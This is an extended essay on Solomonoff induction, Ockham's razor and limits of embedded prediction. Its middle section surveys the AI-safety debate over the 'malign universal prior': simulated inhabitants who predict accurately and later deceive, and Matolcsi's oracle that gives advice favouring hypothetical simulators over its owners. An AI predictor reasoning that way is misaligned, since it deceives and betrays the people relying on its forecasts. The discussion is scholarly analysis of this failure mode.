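$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} \mathbf{E}\left[\big(\xi(1\mid x_{<t}) - \mu(1\mid x_{<t})\big)^2\right] \le \frac{\ln 2}{2}\,K(\mu)$$

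Each term is the squared difference between the mixture's probability for a 1 and the true probability, averaged over the records that μ might produce. If μ takes 500 bits to describe, the terms add up to at most about 173, even if the record never ends.

This follows from the limit on the mixture's extra cumulative loss, which is K(μ) bits here, or K(μ) ln 2 in natural logarithms. By Pinsker's inequality, a predictor whose probability for a bit is wrong by d loses on average at least 2d² more than one with the true probability. The expected sum of the squared errors is therefore at most half of K(μ) ln 2. An error of one half adds a quarter to that sum, so if K(μ) is 500 bits, the expected number of errors that large is less than 700.

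The theorem doesn't show when the errors will happen. Hutter notes that after a fixed number of observations, total bounds give "no guarantee on the next instance".

The theorem also holds if there is a deceiver. If the truth is the 595-bit demon who stops on night 2^40, the limit on total error only rises from 173 to 206. The predictor could do very well for three billion years, be badly wrong on the night Jupiter disappeared, and soon learn to expect an empty sky. By the theorem's standard, this is good prediction. The same would be true if the deceivers were simulated agents who predicted well in order to mislead somebody later. But a small total error does not rule out serious harm if all the harm comes on one night.

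Hutter also gives a limit on the errors still to come, which depends on K(n) and on the number of bits needed to specify the truth given the record. A long notebook leaves few bits to specify if the truth is the planet. But if the truth is a delayed demon, we can learn nothing about t from a notebook that ends before night t, except that it hasn't arrived, so the limit still includes the bits needed to specify the demon and his date.

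### The dates that remain

After 10,000 ordinary nights, the astronomer has ruled out the demons whose dates have passed, but infinitely many later dates remain. *Solomonoff Induction Violates Nicod's Criterion* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) gives a lower bound on the remaining doubt. If the record follows a computable pattern, then after n nights the probability that it will eventually break the pattern is at least a constant times 2^-m(n), where m(n) is the smallest Kolmogorov complexity of any number from n upwards.

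This probability tends to zero, but extremely slowly, because some enormous numbers have very short descriptions. A tower of five 2s, each the exponent of the one below, equals 2^65,536, which has nearly 20,000 digits, yet 20 bits might be enough to describe it. The demon who will stop on that night has a 600-bit program, so the odds against him are 2^100 to 1 and will stay there for as long as anyone watches Jupiter. m(n) grows more slowly than any computable function that increases without limit, so no computable formula can give, for every level of doubt, how long we would have to wait to get below it.

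Under the universal prior, an ordinary observation does not always reduce the doubt. Leike and Hutter show that this prior violates the philosopher Jean Nicod's principle that seeing a black raven always supports the claim that all ravens are black.

The example has three main possible histories. In the first, with probability 1/2, the observer sees only things that are neither black nor ravens, such as green apples. In the second, with probability 1/4, the observer sees only black ravens. In the third, with probability just under 1/4, the observer sees one black raven and then only non-black ravens forever after. The claim that all ravens are black is true in the first two histories, so its initial probability is about 75 percent. If the first observation is a black raven, that rules out the first history. The other two are about equally probable, so the claim's probability drops to about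 50 percent.

An ordinary night can raise the probability of a delayed demon in the same way. If the night refutes other innocent hypotheses, the demon and the planet both become more probable, while the odds between them stay the same.

The example needs a specially chosen machine, but Leike and Hutter prove that violations occur on every universal machine. On any computable record without a non-black raven, belief that all ravens are black falls infinitely often, even though it tends to 1. This happens because some programs print the record so far and then loop forever without printing more. They never print a non-black raven, so their weight counts toward the claim until the next observation rules them out. If the probabilities are rescaled, as Solomonoff preferred, then from some point on every observation in such a record raises the belief.

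Leike and Hutter blame Nicod's principle, not the prior, and cite an example from the statistician I. J. Good. One world has 100 black ravens and a million other birds. Another has 1,000 black ravens, one white raven and a million other birds. A bird picked at random is about ten times as likely to be a black raven in the second world, so picking one is evidence that a white raven exists.

### Changing one's mind as little as possible

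All of these results start from a prior that favours short programs. Kelly shares the worry that this makes the defence of simplicity circular. His own defence is based on how many times a person who is sure to reach the truth eventually might have to change theories on the way. It uses no prior and doesn't assume that the world is simple.

Kelly imagines a machine that emits a finite but unknown number of particles at irregular intervals. Someone who always answers with the number seen so far changes answers at most once per particle. Suppose that after two particles a bolder person says "three". If no more appear, this person must eventually go back to "two" or never reach the truth. A third particle may then appear and force a return to "three". Both people face the same possible changes from then on, but the bolder person has already changed answers unnecessarily. Kelly compares the cautious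 rule to directions to the nearest highway, which a local can give to every lost driver without knowing where any of them lives.

The argument also applies to grue. If the only possibilities are that all emeralds are green or that they are grue for some date, a person who starts with "green" changes theories at most once, when a blue emerald appears. Someone who sees one green emerald and predicts blue from the third onwards may have to switch to "green" if the third is green, then switch again if a later one is blue. In *The Logic of Reliable and Efficient Inquiry*, Schulte (1999) finds that efficient methods predict green in several versions of Goodman's puzzle. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a speaker of the grue language would have to reach the same conclusion, because translation doesn't change which observations refute which theories.

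This gives the astronomer a reason, independent of the choice of machine, not to believe in a delayed demon. An astronomer who believes that Jupiter will vanish on night t may have to change their mind once when it doesn't and again if it vanishes later. Believing in the planet risks only one change of mind, provided that Jupiter either stays or vanishes for good.

The argument is about the worst case, so it doesn't show that the demon is improbable. In *Ockham Efficiency Theorem for Stochastic Empirical Methods*, Kelly and Mayo-Wilson prove that, under certain conditions, every method that departs from the simplest theory does worse in the worst case. They acknowledge that such a method can still do better if the world happens to suit it. For example, an astronomer who guessed the right demon and the right night would never have to change theories.

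The advice also depends on which possibilities we allow. If we knew that Jupiter would vanish on night 20,000 and wondered only whether it would ever come back, then by the same reasoning we should predict its absence from that night on. *An Order-Theoretic Characterization of Consistent Inductive Inference* (2026) describes the choice of possibilities as a separate commitment, which its guarantee of eventually error-free prediction assumes. The universal prior allows every computable sequence, and Kelly says his argument doesn't support Ockham's razor in that setting. A demon could then remove Jupiter, bring it back and remove it again, in any computable pattern. No finite record would single out one pattern, so there would be no ordering of theories like the one by number of particles.

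The argument does not work against the parasitic demon. Kelly and Mayo-Wilson assume that the effects observers will ever see determine which theory is correct, but the planet and a demon who copies it forever produce the same effects. No method could guarantee reaching the right theory, and an astronomer who chose the demon would never have to change theories more often than one who chose the planet.

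## Checking whether the deceiver's world is simpler than ours

Every demon hypothesis so far that could account for a long notebook of observations has contained the planet program, so it has needed more bits than the planet hypothesis. We haven't yet ruled out a deceiver who produces the same observations by a shorter calculation. If that hypothesis were 100 bits shorter than the ordinary one, the odds would be 2^100 to 1 in its favour, and ordinary telescope observations would not change them, because both hypotheses predict the same results.

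Since 2016, researchers who mostly work on AI safety have debated one candidate for the deceiver's world, a universe simpler than ours whose inhabitants decide to imitate what somebody here observes. The argument for it depends on extra program length that we avoided by starting the planet program with a few bodies and a telescope already in place.

### The cost of finding one observer

A full ordinary hypothesis starts from the laws of physics and the first state of the universe, computes everything that follows, and then picks out one notebook. The part that picks out the notebook, called the pointer, has to specify where and when the notebook exists and how to turn ink on paper into 0s and 1s.

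Hutter traces how much information it takes to specify our location through the history of astronomy. A young child takes itself for the centre of the world, so its position is simply (0,0,0). Once the child accepts that it is one of about eight billion people, specifying which one takes 33 bits. In the heliocentric model, we also have to specify which of eight planets we live on, which takes another 3 bits. Later models add still more bits by making the Sun one star among billions, in one galaxy among billions. The newer models explained enough more of the sky to justify the extra bits, but a theory isn't automatically better because it describes a bigger world. Hutter considers string theory in some respects less powerful than the standard model of particle physics until someone specifies which of its many solutions describes our universe.

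The earlier estimates for Beatriz don't include the rule for reading the paper. They were Wu's 175 bits for one person at one second and 328 bits for one cubic metre at one second.

That rule may be the larger part. In the interview *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (Filan, 2022), Kosoy calls it a bridge rule. Physics describes quantum fields and particles, and a bridge rule has to translate them into what a person sees when they turn their head two degrees. Kosoy describes the translation as "something monstrous" compared with the elegant equations. The ordinary hypothesis needs the rule because the equations alone predict nothing about the notebook.

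### Inhabitants who write the record themselves

When Paul Christiano set out the argument in 2016, he imagined someone in 2020 recording a camera's output and using the universal prior to predict what comes next. The predictions would guide decisions with large economic consequences. The ordinary hypothesis must include a pointer to that camera.

The rival begins with a program for some other universe with very short laws. If the program runs long enough, life will probably appear somewhere and spread. Some inhabitants work out their own physics and find that it has a short program. They realize that the universal prior includes this program in its sum, so they can change the prior's predictions by changing their world. They then look for the simplest way to read a string of bits out of their universe, such as the state of one spot at regular intervals. They simulate the Earth to learn what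 the camera there will record, and write that at the chosen spot.

A program that runs their universe and reads that spot therefore prints the camera's data. Once the inhabitants have matched the data for long enough, they can write something false and influence the decision. The program produces a delayed deception without containing a description of our physics, because the inhabitants work out the physics themselves.

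*The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, Mark Xu's account of the argument, uses an analogy to explain how the shortest route to our data could pass through another universe. In a deliberately clumsy version of the programming language Python, the computer ignores any letter or digit outside quotation marks unless the programmer types it ten times in a row. Most programs become nearly ten times as long. But Python has a command, "exec", that runs a piece of quoted text as a program, so the shortest way to write almost any long program is to type those four letters ten times each and put ordinary Python inside the quotation marks. Ordinary Python is more convenient even though it has to be reached through the clumsy version, and a second universe might likewise be a more convenient way to reach the camera.

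### How small such a universe could be

Xu estimates the size of the rival program from Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die according to how many of their neighbours are alive. Programmers competing to write the shortest code have produced versions of 6, 32, 39 and 96 bytes in different languages. Xu takes the shortest, adds 8 bytes for an 8-by-8-cell starting pattern and 2 bytes for a rule that reads one cell at long intervals, and gets about 16 bytes, or 128 bits. Since these are guesses, Xu gives a range of 10 to 1,000 bytes (80 to 8,000 bits) for a universe with purposeful inhabitants.

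The starting pattern is the weakest of these guesses. The smallest pattern that grows forever in the Game of Life has 10 live cells, and a related game has a 12-cell pattern that copies itself. Both fit easily into the box, but growth and copying fall far short of intelligence, and nobody has shown that any pattern that small leads to it.

Xu compares these figures with the information in the observer's record. The record shows, among other things, that the observer uses the universal prior, on a particular universal machine, to make an important decision. Xu estimates this information at a million bytes or more, but acknowledges that the reasoning behind the estimate may be backwards. Any program that fits the record would then need at least a million bytes, and specifying the simple universe would take at most a thousand of them. The rest could specify a universe whose inhabitants care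 about this particular decision.

This shows that a program of that size has room for a second universe, but not that including one is an advantage. If the megabyte can't be compressed, the ordinary hypothesis also needs a million bytes to match it. If it can be compressed, the shortest program may be much smaller. We still have to compare how many bytes the second universe adds to the program with how many it removes.

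Part of the saving comes from the inhabitants' choice of victims. They gain nothing by imitating a user whose universal machine makes their universe long to describe. Xu guesses that between one universe in a million and one in a billion uses a machine that makes theirs short to describe, and that one decision in a thousand is important. By ignoring the rest, they can give each remaining decision a billion to a trillion times as much attention, which saves 30 to 40 bits. That doesn't cover the 128 bits for their universe, so the rest of the saving has to come from the pointer.

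### Why the deceit itself adds no bits

The delayed demon who copies Jupiter's orbit needed 80 bits more than the planet, plus K(t) to specify his date. Xu argues that here, a program that predicts well and then deceives need not be longer than one that only predicts well. The opposite view, which Xu calls "malign implies complex", assumes that somebody has to write the deceit into the program. The program contains only the laws of a universe, a starting pattern and a place to read from. The universe's inhabitants deceive because they have aims and see that accurate predictions now will give them influence later. An honest version would be longer, because it would need extra code to stop them.

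The reply is consistent with the formula for the delayed demon, because a program that prints a break on night t still can't be much shorter than K(t). The inhabitants can therefore choose only a date that their own universe's program can generate.

A choice does take bits to specify if the inhabitants might have made a different one. If only one such universe in a thousand produces inhabitants who attempt the deception, the program needs about 10 extra bits to single out a universe where they do. Christiano accepts this and considers the extra length small.

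Xu also considers whether inhabitants can control the places that are easiest to read. In the Game of Life, one simple choice is to read a cell that was alive at the start, beginning at the first moment. But by the time anybody evolves, the output from that cell will already include a long string unrelated to our camera. Christiano answers that the ordinary hypothesis has the same problem, because the camera also appears late in its universe's history. A late starting time may not take many bits to specify, as in the example of the date 2^40.

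Inhabitants of different universes might want opposite things, so their efforts could cancel out. Xu expects the simplest universe to dominate, since each extra bit needed to describe a universe halves its weight. If a hundred universes were equally simple, the inhabitants of each could act with a probability of 1 percent and otherwise leave the others to act.

### Where the balance tips

Charlie Steiner's first intuition was that there are too few simple worlds to deceive all the complicated ones, but he changed his mind after estimating program lengths. A person who takes in 10^7 bits a second for 80 years receives about 10^16 bits. A program that simulated only the Earth would have to list the states of about 10^51 electrons, at roughly a bit each. That list would be 10^35 times as long as a record of everything the person took in, so the program is useless as an explanation of that record.

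The whole universe takes fewer bits to describe than the present state of the Earth, because its laws and starting state may be much simpler. Steiner allows a few hundred bits for them. The program must then describe the observer's type, which might take a few thousand bits for a simple computer and about 10^8 bits for a human, the amount of functional information in our DNA. Finally, it needs a code that distinguishes this observer from all others of the same type.

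The deception needs a second universe, a rule for reading it, and a code for the record the inhabitants are imitating. Steiner splits this last code into two parts. One part says which universe the victim lives in, and takes as many bits as our physics does. The other picks the victim out of everyone in that universe who uses the universal prior. Our physics therefore appears on both sides and cancels out. With an illustrative 300 bits for our physics and Xu's 128 for the second universe, the comparison is

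| Part of the program | Ordinary hypothesis | Deception |
|---|---|---|
| Our physics | 300 | 300 |
| Second universe and its reading rule | 0 | 128 |
| Picking out the observer | P | T |

P is the length of the ordinary pointer, which has to find the observer among everything that exists and read the data. T is the number of bits needed to find the same observer among the inhabitants' victims. The deception is shorter if

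$$P - T > 128$$

Suppose the inhabitants imitate ten billion records from our universe, so that T is 33. With Wu's 175 bits for P, the deception hypothesis is 14 bits shorter than the ordinary one, which gives odds of about 16,000 to 1 in its favour. If P is 328 bits, it is 167 bits shorter. But the uncertainty about the length of the second universe is enough to change which hypothesis is shorter. If that universe takes 8,000 bits, at the top of Xu's range, the ordinary hypothesis is shorter by more than 7,700 bits for either value of P.

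Steiner argues that the result depends on how unusual the victim is. If only one person in the universe uses the prior, T is close to zero and the deceiver's world is simpler. If every similar observer uses it, finding the right one takes the same number of bits under either hypothesis, so the deception adds a second universe without saving any bits. The first user ever to make a crucial decision with the prior would be easy to describe, and so would again be at risk. Steiner concludes that the argument is correct but has little practical importance, because nobody can compute the universal prior.

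Two parts of the comparison are less secure than the rest. Steiner counts observers across all the branches of quantum mechanics, which makes the final code in the ordinary pointer very long. But more branches also mean more users of the prior. If one person in ten billion uses it in every branch, restricting the search to users saves 33 bits, however many branches there are.

Steiner also expects the two reading rules to differ only slightly in length, but if Kosoy is right about bridge rules, the difference could be thousands of bits. The ordinary hypothesis needs a program that finds a camera, while the inhabitants of the deceiver's world can recognize one by studying a simulated Earth. This is the strongest part of the case for the deception, because finding the camera is the hardest part of specifying the pointer, and the inhabitants would do it without making their hypothesis longer.

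### Whether the inhabitants know where to write

Michael Cohen objects that the inhabitants can't know which part of their world the program prints. Their universe exists on the universal machine's work tape, and nothing on the output tape affects it, so they can't find out by experiment what the machine has printed. For every machine that prints a 1 in certain circumstances, there is an equally simple one that prints a 0 instead. A spot that seems special to the inhabitants may have nothing to do with the output.

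Cohen gives an example in which the inhabitants know everything about their machine except its printing instructions. The machine has 80 of these, and each can print a 0, print a 1 or do nothing, which leaves 3^80 (about 2^127) possibilities. If all are equally likely, being more intelligent won't help the inhabitants guess the right one.

Christiano replies that the inhabitants only need a better chance of success than the camera has. Almost no printing rule reads out what they write, but the same is true of the data from a camera on Earth. That data may end up as magnetic patterns on a hard disk that is moving through space. In a universe like the Game of Life, a rule that finds and decodes such a disk would be far longer than a rule that reads one cell at successive moments. The inhabitants can also write the same data in many places at once, such as star-sized clumps of matter and the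 most energetic events their physics allows. The symmetry between 0 and 1 halves the chances of both hypotheses, so it doesn't favour either.

Cohen accepted that some printing rules are shorter than others and withdrew the claim that the inhabitants are completely ignorant. The inhabitants have an advantage because they look only for people who make important decisions with the universal prior. Cohen pointed out that an honest program could also search possible universes for such people and print what they observe, with no inhabitants in between to change the data later. To compare the two, Cohen estimated how many bits each step takes.

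| What the program has to ensure | Cohen's estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Purposeful inhabitants emerge | 18 | 10–50 |
| The machine has printed nothing before they act | 18 | 10–30 |
| They guess correctly how to control the output | 40 | 18–150 |
| They decide to print what important decision-makers observe | 15 | 8–35 |
| They decide to deceive at a later point | 5 | 1–12 |
| Total for the deception | 96 | |
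| An honest program searches for the decision-makers directly | 30 | 18–100 |

Cohen gives each range a 50% chance of containing the figure he would settle on after an hour's thought. He leaves out the bits needed to pick out one decision-maker, because they are the same for both programs. On these figures the honest program is 66 bits shorter, which makes it about 10^20 times as probable. After further discussion, Cohen reduced the 40-bit figure to 25, which narrows the gap to 51 bits.

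The honest program is an ordinary hypothesis with a better pointer. If it works, the inhabitants gain no advantage from being selective, because the ordinary hypothesis can select in the same way. But 30 bits, about four letters of text, seems very little for a rule that recognizes an important decision and the data behind it. The deceiver's program doesn't need such a rule, because its inhabitants can understand what a decision is.

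Christiano goes further, arguing that a rule that searches for signals somebody built to be found should be simpler than any rule that searches for important decision-makers. Cohen's first impression was that the two rules would differ by no more than 8 to 15 bits. Christiano also noted that the 15 and 5 bits for the inhabitants' decisions imply that only about one civilization in a million would attempt the deception, which he found surprisingly low but not indefensible. Neither of them wrote any of these programs, so the table's numbers are intuitions stated too precisely.

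### The same argument with ordinary simulations

David Matolcsi thinks the universal prior has distracted people from a simpler point. His essay *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument* imagines an oracle, a machine that always gives its honest best prediction. Its owners ask whether their president will be happier in ten years if they fight their alien neighbours or give in to them. By any normal calculation, they should fight. But the oracle reasons that civilizations elsewhere may run millions of simulations of moments like this one, using little compute, to influence real oracles, so it is probably in a simulation itself. It estimates that most simulators would prefer the aliens to win and would reward advice to give in. It therefore predicts that the president will be happier if they give in.

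Matolcsi matches this story to Christiano's argument step by step. In the story, simulators outweigh the real world because they run a great many copies. In Christiano's version, they may run only one copy, but they put it at a place with a short description in a universe with a short program. Matolcsi says that if very simple universes can't support life, the argument can rely instead on simulators in universes like ours.

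The fallback still depends on pointer lengths. Leuenberger (2017), in *Applications of Algorithmic Probability to the Philosophy of Mind*, applies Hutter's rule about locating the observer to the question of whether we are simulated. Let S be the number of simulated minds and R the number of real ones, and let s and r be the average weights of the programs that extract one mind of each kind from the physical record of the universe. The odds of being simulated are then

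$$\frac{S}{R} \times \frac{s}{r}$$

If each simulated person gets the same weight as each real one, a thousand simulated people for every real one gives odds of about 2^10 to 1 that we are simulated. But if reading a mind out of a computer takes 20 bits more than reading one out of a brain, the odds become 2^10 to 1 against, and if it takes 20 bits fewer, they rise to 2^30 to 1 in favour. Leuenberger sees no reason to expect the two weights to be even roughly equal, and concludes that comparing the numbers of simulated and real people doesn't settle whether we are simulated.

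Matolcsi also argues that the oracle's owners should instead have asked it which choice has the better expected results, weighting each possibility by how much their choice would affect if it were true. A decision made in the real world can affect a whole civilization's future, while one made in a simulation that takes little computing power affects almost nothing. This is sensible advice for the owners, who can then act as if they were in the real world. It doesn't help somebody who wants to know whether the sky contains a planet, since the probability of being deceived is as high as before.

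### Whether the fault lies in where the observer stands

Cole Wyeth long doubted Christiano's malign prior argument. If the universal prior is the right way to weigh evidence and it gives a simulation a high probability, then we should believe in the simulation, and nobody has tricked us. Wyeth partly gives up this objection in *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (2025). We know that whoever makes predictions about our universe is a physical part of it, but the universal prior doesn't include this knowledge. Before it has any data, it doesn't favor a brain over the inside of a star or a cloud of dust as a source of observations. An ordinary hypothesis therefore needs bits to state that the observations come from a thinking being, which any thinking being could have taken for granted.

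The deception hypothesis gets this information from the inhabitants of the deceiver's world, who care only about thinking beings. Wyeth compares the result to an argument for intelligent design in which someone concludes that only a creator interested in minds could explain why they are a mind rather than a rock, because this seems so unlikely. But being a mind is surprising only to someone who started by treating minds and rocks alike.

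Kosoy concludes more generally that the trouble comes from stating hypotheses in terms of what the observer will see rather than what the universe contains. In the interview with Filan, Kosoy gives the example of a towel thrown over a camera, which turns every pixel black. If a reasoner's hypotheses are about pixels, "the laws of physics change when every pixel is black" takes only a few more bits than ordinary physics, because a black image is easy to describe. A physicist would find this hypothesis absurd, because a law of nature would have to mention one particular camera.

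Kosoy and Alexander Appel propose an alternative called infra-Bayesian physicalism. Its hypotheses describe the universe from outside, with no observer at the centre. A reasoner who knows their own source code looks through the described universe for places where that code is running, and expects to see whatever inputs it receives there. Because the program for the universe no longer needs a bridge rule to one camera, deceivers can't gain an advantage by offering a simpler one. Kosoy says that under the usual approach they might save 100 bits this way, which would make their victim almost certain of being in a simulation.

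Kosoy also conjectures, and hopes to prove, that different observers in the same universe who think in this way will reach the same conclusions from the same evidence. Observers who don't think in this way may disagree. For example, the victim of Christiano's deceivers concludes that the world is a simulation, while a colleague in the next room with the same evidence has no reason to. Kosoy adds that some reasoners who start from the observer's side might discover the physicalist view for themselves, which would remove part of the problem without changing the prior.

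Hutter counted the pointer's length to deal with theories of nothing, which contain every possible continuation of the notebook. Without the pointer, a physicalist needs some other rule for what to expect when the same code runs in many places and receives different inputs.

### What each side has to assume

For the deception to be shorter, there must be a universe that supports life and takes fewer bits to describe than the pointer saves. Its inhabitants must evolve early enough, or act at a simple enough date, that specifying when they act doesn't use up the saving. Wyeth credits this difficulty to Abram Demski. The inhabitants must also care about events in universes they can never visit, which Wyeth suspects may be a philosophical mistake. They need enough computing power to simulate us, and our universe must be one that a program can simulate.

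The argument also requires a victim who relies on the universal prior. *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument* points out that nobody can compute this prior, so strictly speaking, the inhabitants of a program could neither use it nor simulate anyone who did. Defenders answer that the inhabitants and the victim can both use approximations. In a comment on Xu's essay, Kosoy says the victim need only prefer simple hypotheses, state them from the observer's point of view, and be clever enough to work out what other universes are probably like.

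Those who think the ordinary hypothesis is shorter need only show that the pointer is short, or that an honest program can select important observers in as few bits as the inhabitants do. They can also argue, as Cohen first did, that the inhabitants know too little about where to write. They can't appeal to the rule that a copy always takes more bits than the original, because this deception doesn't contain the original.

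Wyeth argues that important moments with short descriptions become rarer over time, so an observer who passes many of them without an intervention should gradually stop expecting one. Wei Dai replies that the simulators can abandon each simulation once they have interfered with it and start a new one from the latest undisturbed state. The simulations' total weight would then stay the same however long the real world continued undisturbed. Wyeth accepts that the fear of an intervention could last for many years, but guesses that the universal prior probably can't be manipulated this way in practice.

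The astronomer's notebook is a poor target on any of these accounts, because a false position for Jupiter would give the inhabitants of another universe no useful influence. Xu speculates that some inhabitants might want to predict unimportant things for their own sake. But if they imitate every record in our universe, finding this notebook among their imitations takes about as many bits as finding it among the records themselves. Specifying their universe then adds 128 bits without reducing the bits needed to locate the notebook, so the deception hypothesis is shorter only if the bridge rule for ink on paper takes more than 128 bits.

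## What an observer inside the universe cannot check

Nobody has written the programs whose lengths we have been comparing. Suppose the astronomer writes one that contains the laws of physics and the first state of the universe, and an enormous computer runs it up to tonight and prints what the notebook should contain. If every digit matched, we would know that the ordinary hypothesis predicts the notebook, which so far we have only assumed.

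A match wouldn't count against a demon who runs the same program, since he would show the astronomer the same digits. Even getting a match is difficult, because the astronomer is an embedded observer, a physical part of the universe that the program has to simulate, and the computer is part of that universe too. The computer is small and slow compared with the universe, and it has to predict itself. Nobody can prove in general that a program is the shortest one, and the universal prior may leave out the actual world. These four obstacles differ greatly in strength.

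### Size and speed

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) contrasts two characters, Alexei and Emmy. Alexei plays a video game and is clever enough to hold the whole game in his head, along with every other game it might be. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to understand. She is smaller than that world, so she can't store a fully detailed model of it, which would have to include a model of Emmy as big as Emmy herself.

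A computer with n bits of memory can be in 2^n states. If everything outside it takes another m bits to describe, the universe has 2^(n+m) states, so the memory can't hold a different description for each. Even if m is only 10, each state of the memory corresponds to an average of 1,024 states of the universe.

But a hypothesis doesn't have to list the state of everything. It can specify just the laws and the starting state, which may take only a few hundred bits. Demski and Garrabrant point out that an observer could know the true physics and starting conditions and still be able to work out their consequences only roughly. They call this logical uncertainty. Bayes' rule needs the probability that each hypothesis gives to the notebook's contents, and an astronomer who has the right program but can't run it doesn't know that probability.

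The need for a computer to simulate itself simulating itself, and so on without end, does not prevent it from simulating its own universe, because a program can contain its own description. Consider the instruction: Print the following twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Print the following twice, the second time in quotation marks:". Anyone who follows it writes out the whole instruction again. A theorem of the logician Stephen Kleene generalizes this to any computation on the text of a program: some program performs that computation on its own text.

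Wolpert (2024), in *What computer science has to say about the simulation hypothesis*, uses Kleene's theorem to prove that a universe can contain a complete simulation of itself. The proof assumes that a program can compute how the universe changes, and that the universe contains a computer that can run any program and add memory whenever it needs more. Let g(t, w, n) be the state of the whole universe after time t, if the computer starts with program n and everything else starts in state w. Then for any t there is a program n* such that

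$$\text{output of } n^* \text{ on } w \;=\; g(t, w, n^*)$$

Since n* appears on both sides, the output includes the state of the computer itself at time t, partway through running n*.

One of Wolpert's examples helps explain this. Suppose we give a laptop a record of everything outside it at midnight and then isolate it. Until noon it only counts the seconds. Its own state at noon is easy to write down, because it consists of the midnight record and the counter. During the afternoon the laptop uses the record to calculate the state of the outside world at noon. When it finishes, it has a full description of the universe at noon, including itself. Wolpert calls this a mild form of cheating, and shows how to make the laptop do more of the calculation before noon.

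However, the laptop can't finish by noon. If it did, its memory at noon would contain a description of both the outside world and that same memory. The outside world takes at least one bit to describe, so the contents of the memory would have to be longer than themselves. Wolpert proves in this way that a self-simulation always finishes later than the moment it simulates, so it can only reconstruct the past.

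This obstacle is overwhelming in practice, because nobody could record the state of everything outside a laptop, and Wolpert allows that cosmology may prevent our universe from containing a computer with unlimited memory. But it is weaker in principle than it looks, because the astronomer only wanted to check a notebook that already exists, and the theorem about delay doesn't rule that out.

### A device that does the opposite

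Suppose a predictor has to announce at eleven o'clock whether a lamp will be on at noon, and a relay sets the lamp to the opposite of whatever it announces. The prediction will be wrong however much the predictor knows and however fast it calculates.

Ismael, in *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences*, calls a machine like this a counterpredictive device. The paper argues against Laplace's idea of an intellect that could calculate the whole future from its knowledge of every force and position in nature. The lamp involves neither chance nor free will. Somebody whose forecast never reaches the relay can predict the lamp perfectly by working out what the predictor will announce and forecasting the opposite. A universe can therefore be deterministic even if nobody inside it can announce a correct forecast of the lamp.

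The predictor could try to avoid this problem by sealing its forecast in an envelope. Wolpert's more general argument covers this case because it treats the forecast itself as one of the facts to predict. *Physical limits of inference* (Wolpert, 2007) shows that devices that observe, predict or remember share a mathematical structure, and *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge* (Wolpert, 2017) presents that structure more simply.

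Let U be the set of all possible histories of the universe. An inference device consists of two functions on U. The first, X(u), gives the device's setup in history u, including the question asked. The second, Y(u), gives its answer, 1 for yes and −1 for no. The device infers a physical quantity if, for each value the quantity could have, there is a setup such that the device correctly answers "Does the quantity have this value?" in every history with that setup.

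For every device there is something it can't infer, namely its own answer. To infer that, it would need a setup that guarantees a correct reply to the question "Is your answer no?" It would have to answer yes exactly when its answer was no, so in every history with that setup

$$Y(u) = -Y(u)$$

which is impossible when Y can only be 1 or −1. The answer might be a light on the front of a machine, so this is a question about a physical fact. The proof doesn't depend on chaos, quantum uncertainty or slow computers. Wolpert notes that it would apply even in a finite clockwork universe, and to a device more powerful than any ordinary computer.

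A second device may be able to infer the first one's answer, but the two can't infer each other if we can set them up independently. Suppose we ask one device, Bob, whether Alice's answer is yes, and ask the other, Alice, whether Bob's answer is no. Bob is right only if their answers are the same, and Alice is right only if they differ, so they can't both be right. So in any group of independent devices, at most one can infer all the others. Adding an overseer that chooses the best device for each question doesn't help, because the overseer and the devices together form one larger device, which can't infer its own answer either.

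These proofs are conclusive, but they guarantee only that each device has some blind spot, and the one they identify concerns the device's own answer. They don't identify a blind spot about Jupiter, because Jupiter doesn't respond to forecasts. Demski and Garrabrant give the example of someone trying to map the final route of an unfinished road while the builders look at the map and build the road somewhere else. The same person could map a finished road without this problem.

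Thomas Breuer proved a related limit on measurement in *The impossibility of accurate state self-measurements* (1995). No observer can distinguish all the present states of a system that contains the observer, whether the system is classical or quantum, deterministic or random. *Quantum Information and Wave function Collapse* (2008) explains the classical case by noting that an observer has fewer degrees of freedom than the whole system, much as a computer's memory has fewer states than the universe.

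For example, suppose the observer's memory is a single bit that records whether a switch is on. The memory and the switch together have four states, and in two of them the memory is wrong. To the observer, a switch that is on and correctly recorded looks the same as a switch that is off and wrongly recorded. The observer could use a second bit to check the first, but would then have to check the second. *Undecidable classical properties of observers* similarly concludes that an observer can't establish that their own observation was perfect. A second observer might be able to establish this, but would face the same problem with their own observation.

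Breuer's theorem doesn't strengthen the sceptic's original complaint. We defined the demon to produce the same notebook entries as the planet, so we already knew that the entries couldn't distinguish the two. The theorem shows that an observer inside the universe cannot tell some of its states apart, but it gives no reason to think the deceptive one is likely.

### No proof that a program is the shortest

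The astronomer would also like to know that no deception has a shorter program than the planet, but no procedure computes K(x) for every x. The proof turns Berry's paradox into a program. Suppose a 2,000-bit program could compute K. With perhaps 100 more bits, we could write a program that goes through all strings in order, computes K for each, and prints the first string whose complexity is at least a million bits. This 2,100-bit program would print a string that no program shorter than a million bits can print, which is a contradiction.

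*How incomputable is Kolmogorov complexity?* (2020) gives a stronger result. Even a program that is allowed to skip most strings cannot compute K for infinitely many strings without making an error.

We can still approach K from above by running every program a few steps at a time and recording the length of the shortest one that has printed the notebook so far. The recorded length eventually reaches K and stays there. But *Dialectics for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) explains that we can't in general certify that it has reached K, because shorter programs may still be running and one of them might yet print the notebook.

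Mathematical proof helps only up to a point. Ferbus-Zanda and Grigorieff present a theorem that Gregory Chaitin published in 1971. For any theory that includes ordinary arithmetic, has axioms that a program can list, and assumes nothing false, there is a number c such that the theory never proves of any particular string that its complexity exceeds c.

The reason is that a program could search through the theory's proofs until it found one that some string has complexity at least n, and then print that string. The program needs only the digits of n and a fixed number of other bits. If n is large enough, the program is shorter than n bits, so the statement it found must be false. Yet most statements of this kind are true, because there are few short programs. More than 99.9 percent of all million-bit strings have complexity at least 999,990.

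The astronomer's 500-bit program therefore gives only an upper limit on the length of the shortest program that prints the notebook. Ruling out a deception of 450 bits or less would require showing that none of the roughly 2^451 programs that short prints the notebook by way of a deceiver. Chaitin's theorem may not rule out such a proof, because its constant c could be larger than 450, but no general method would find one.

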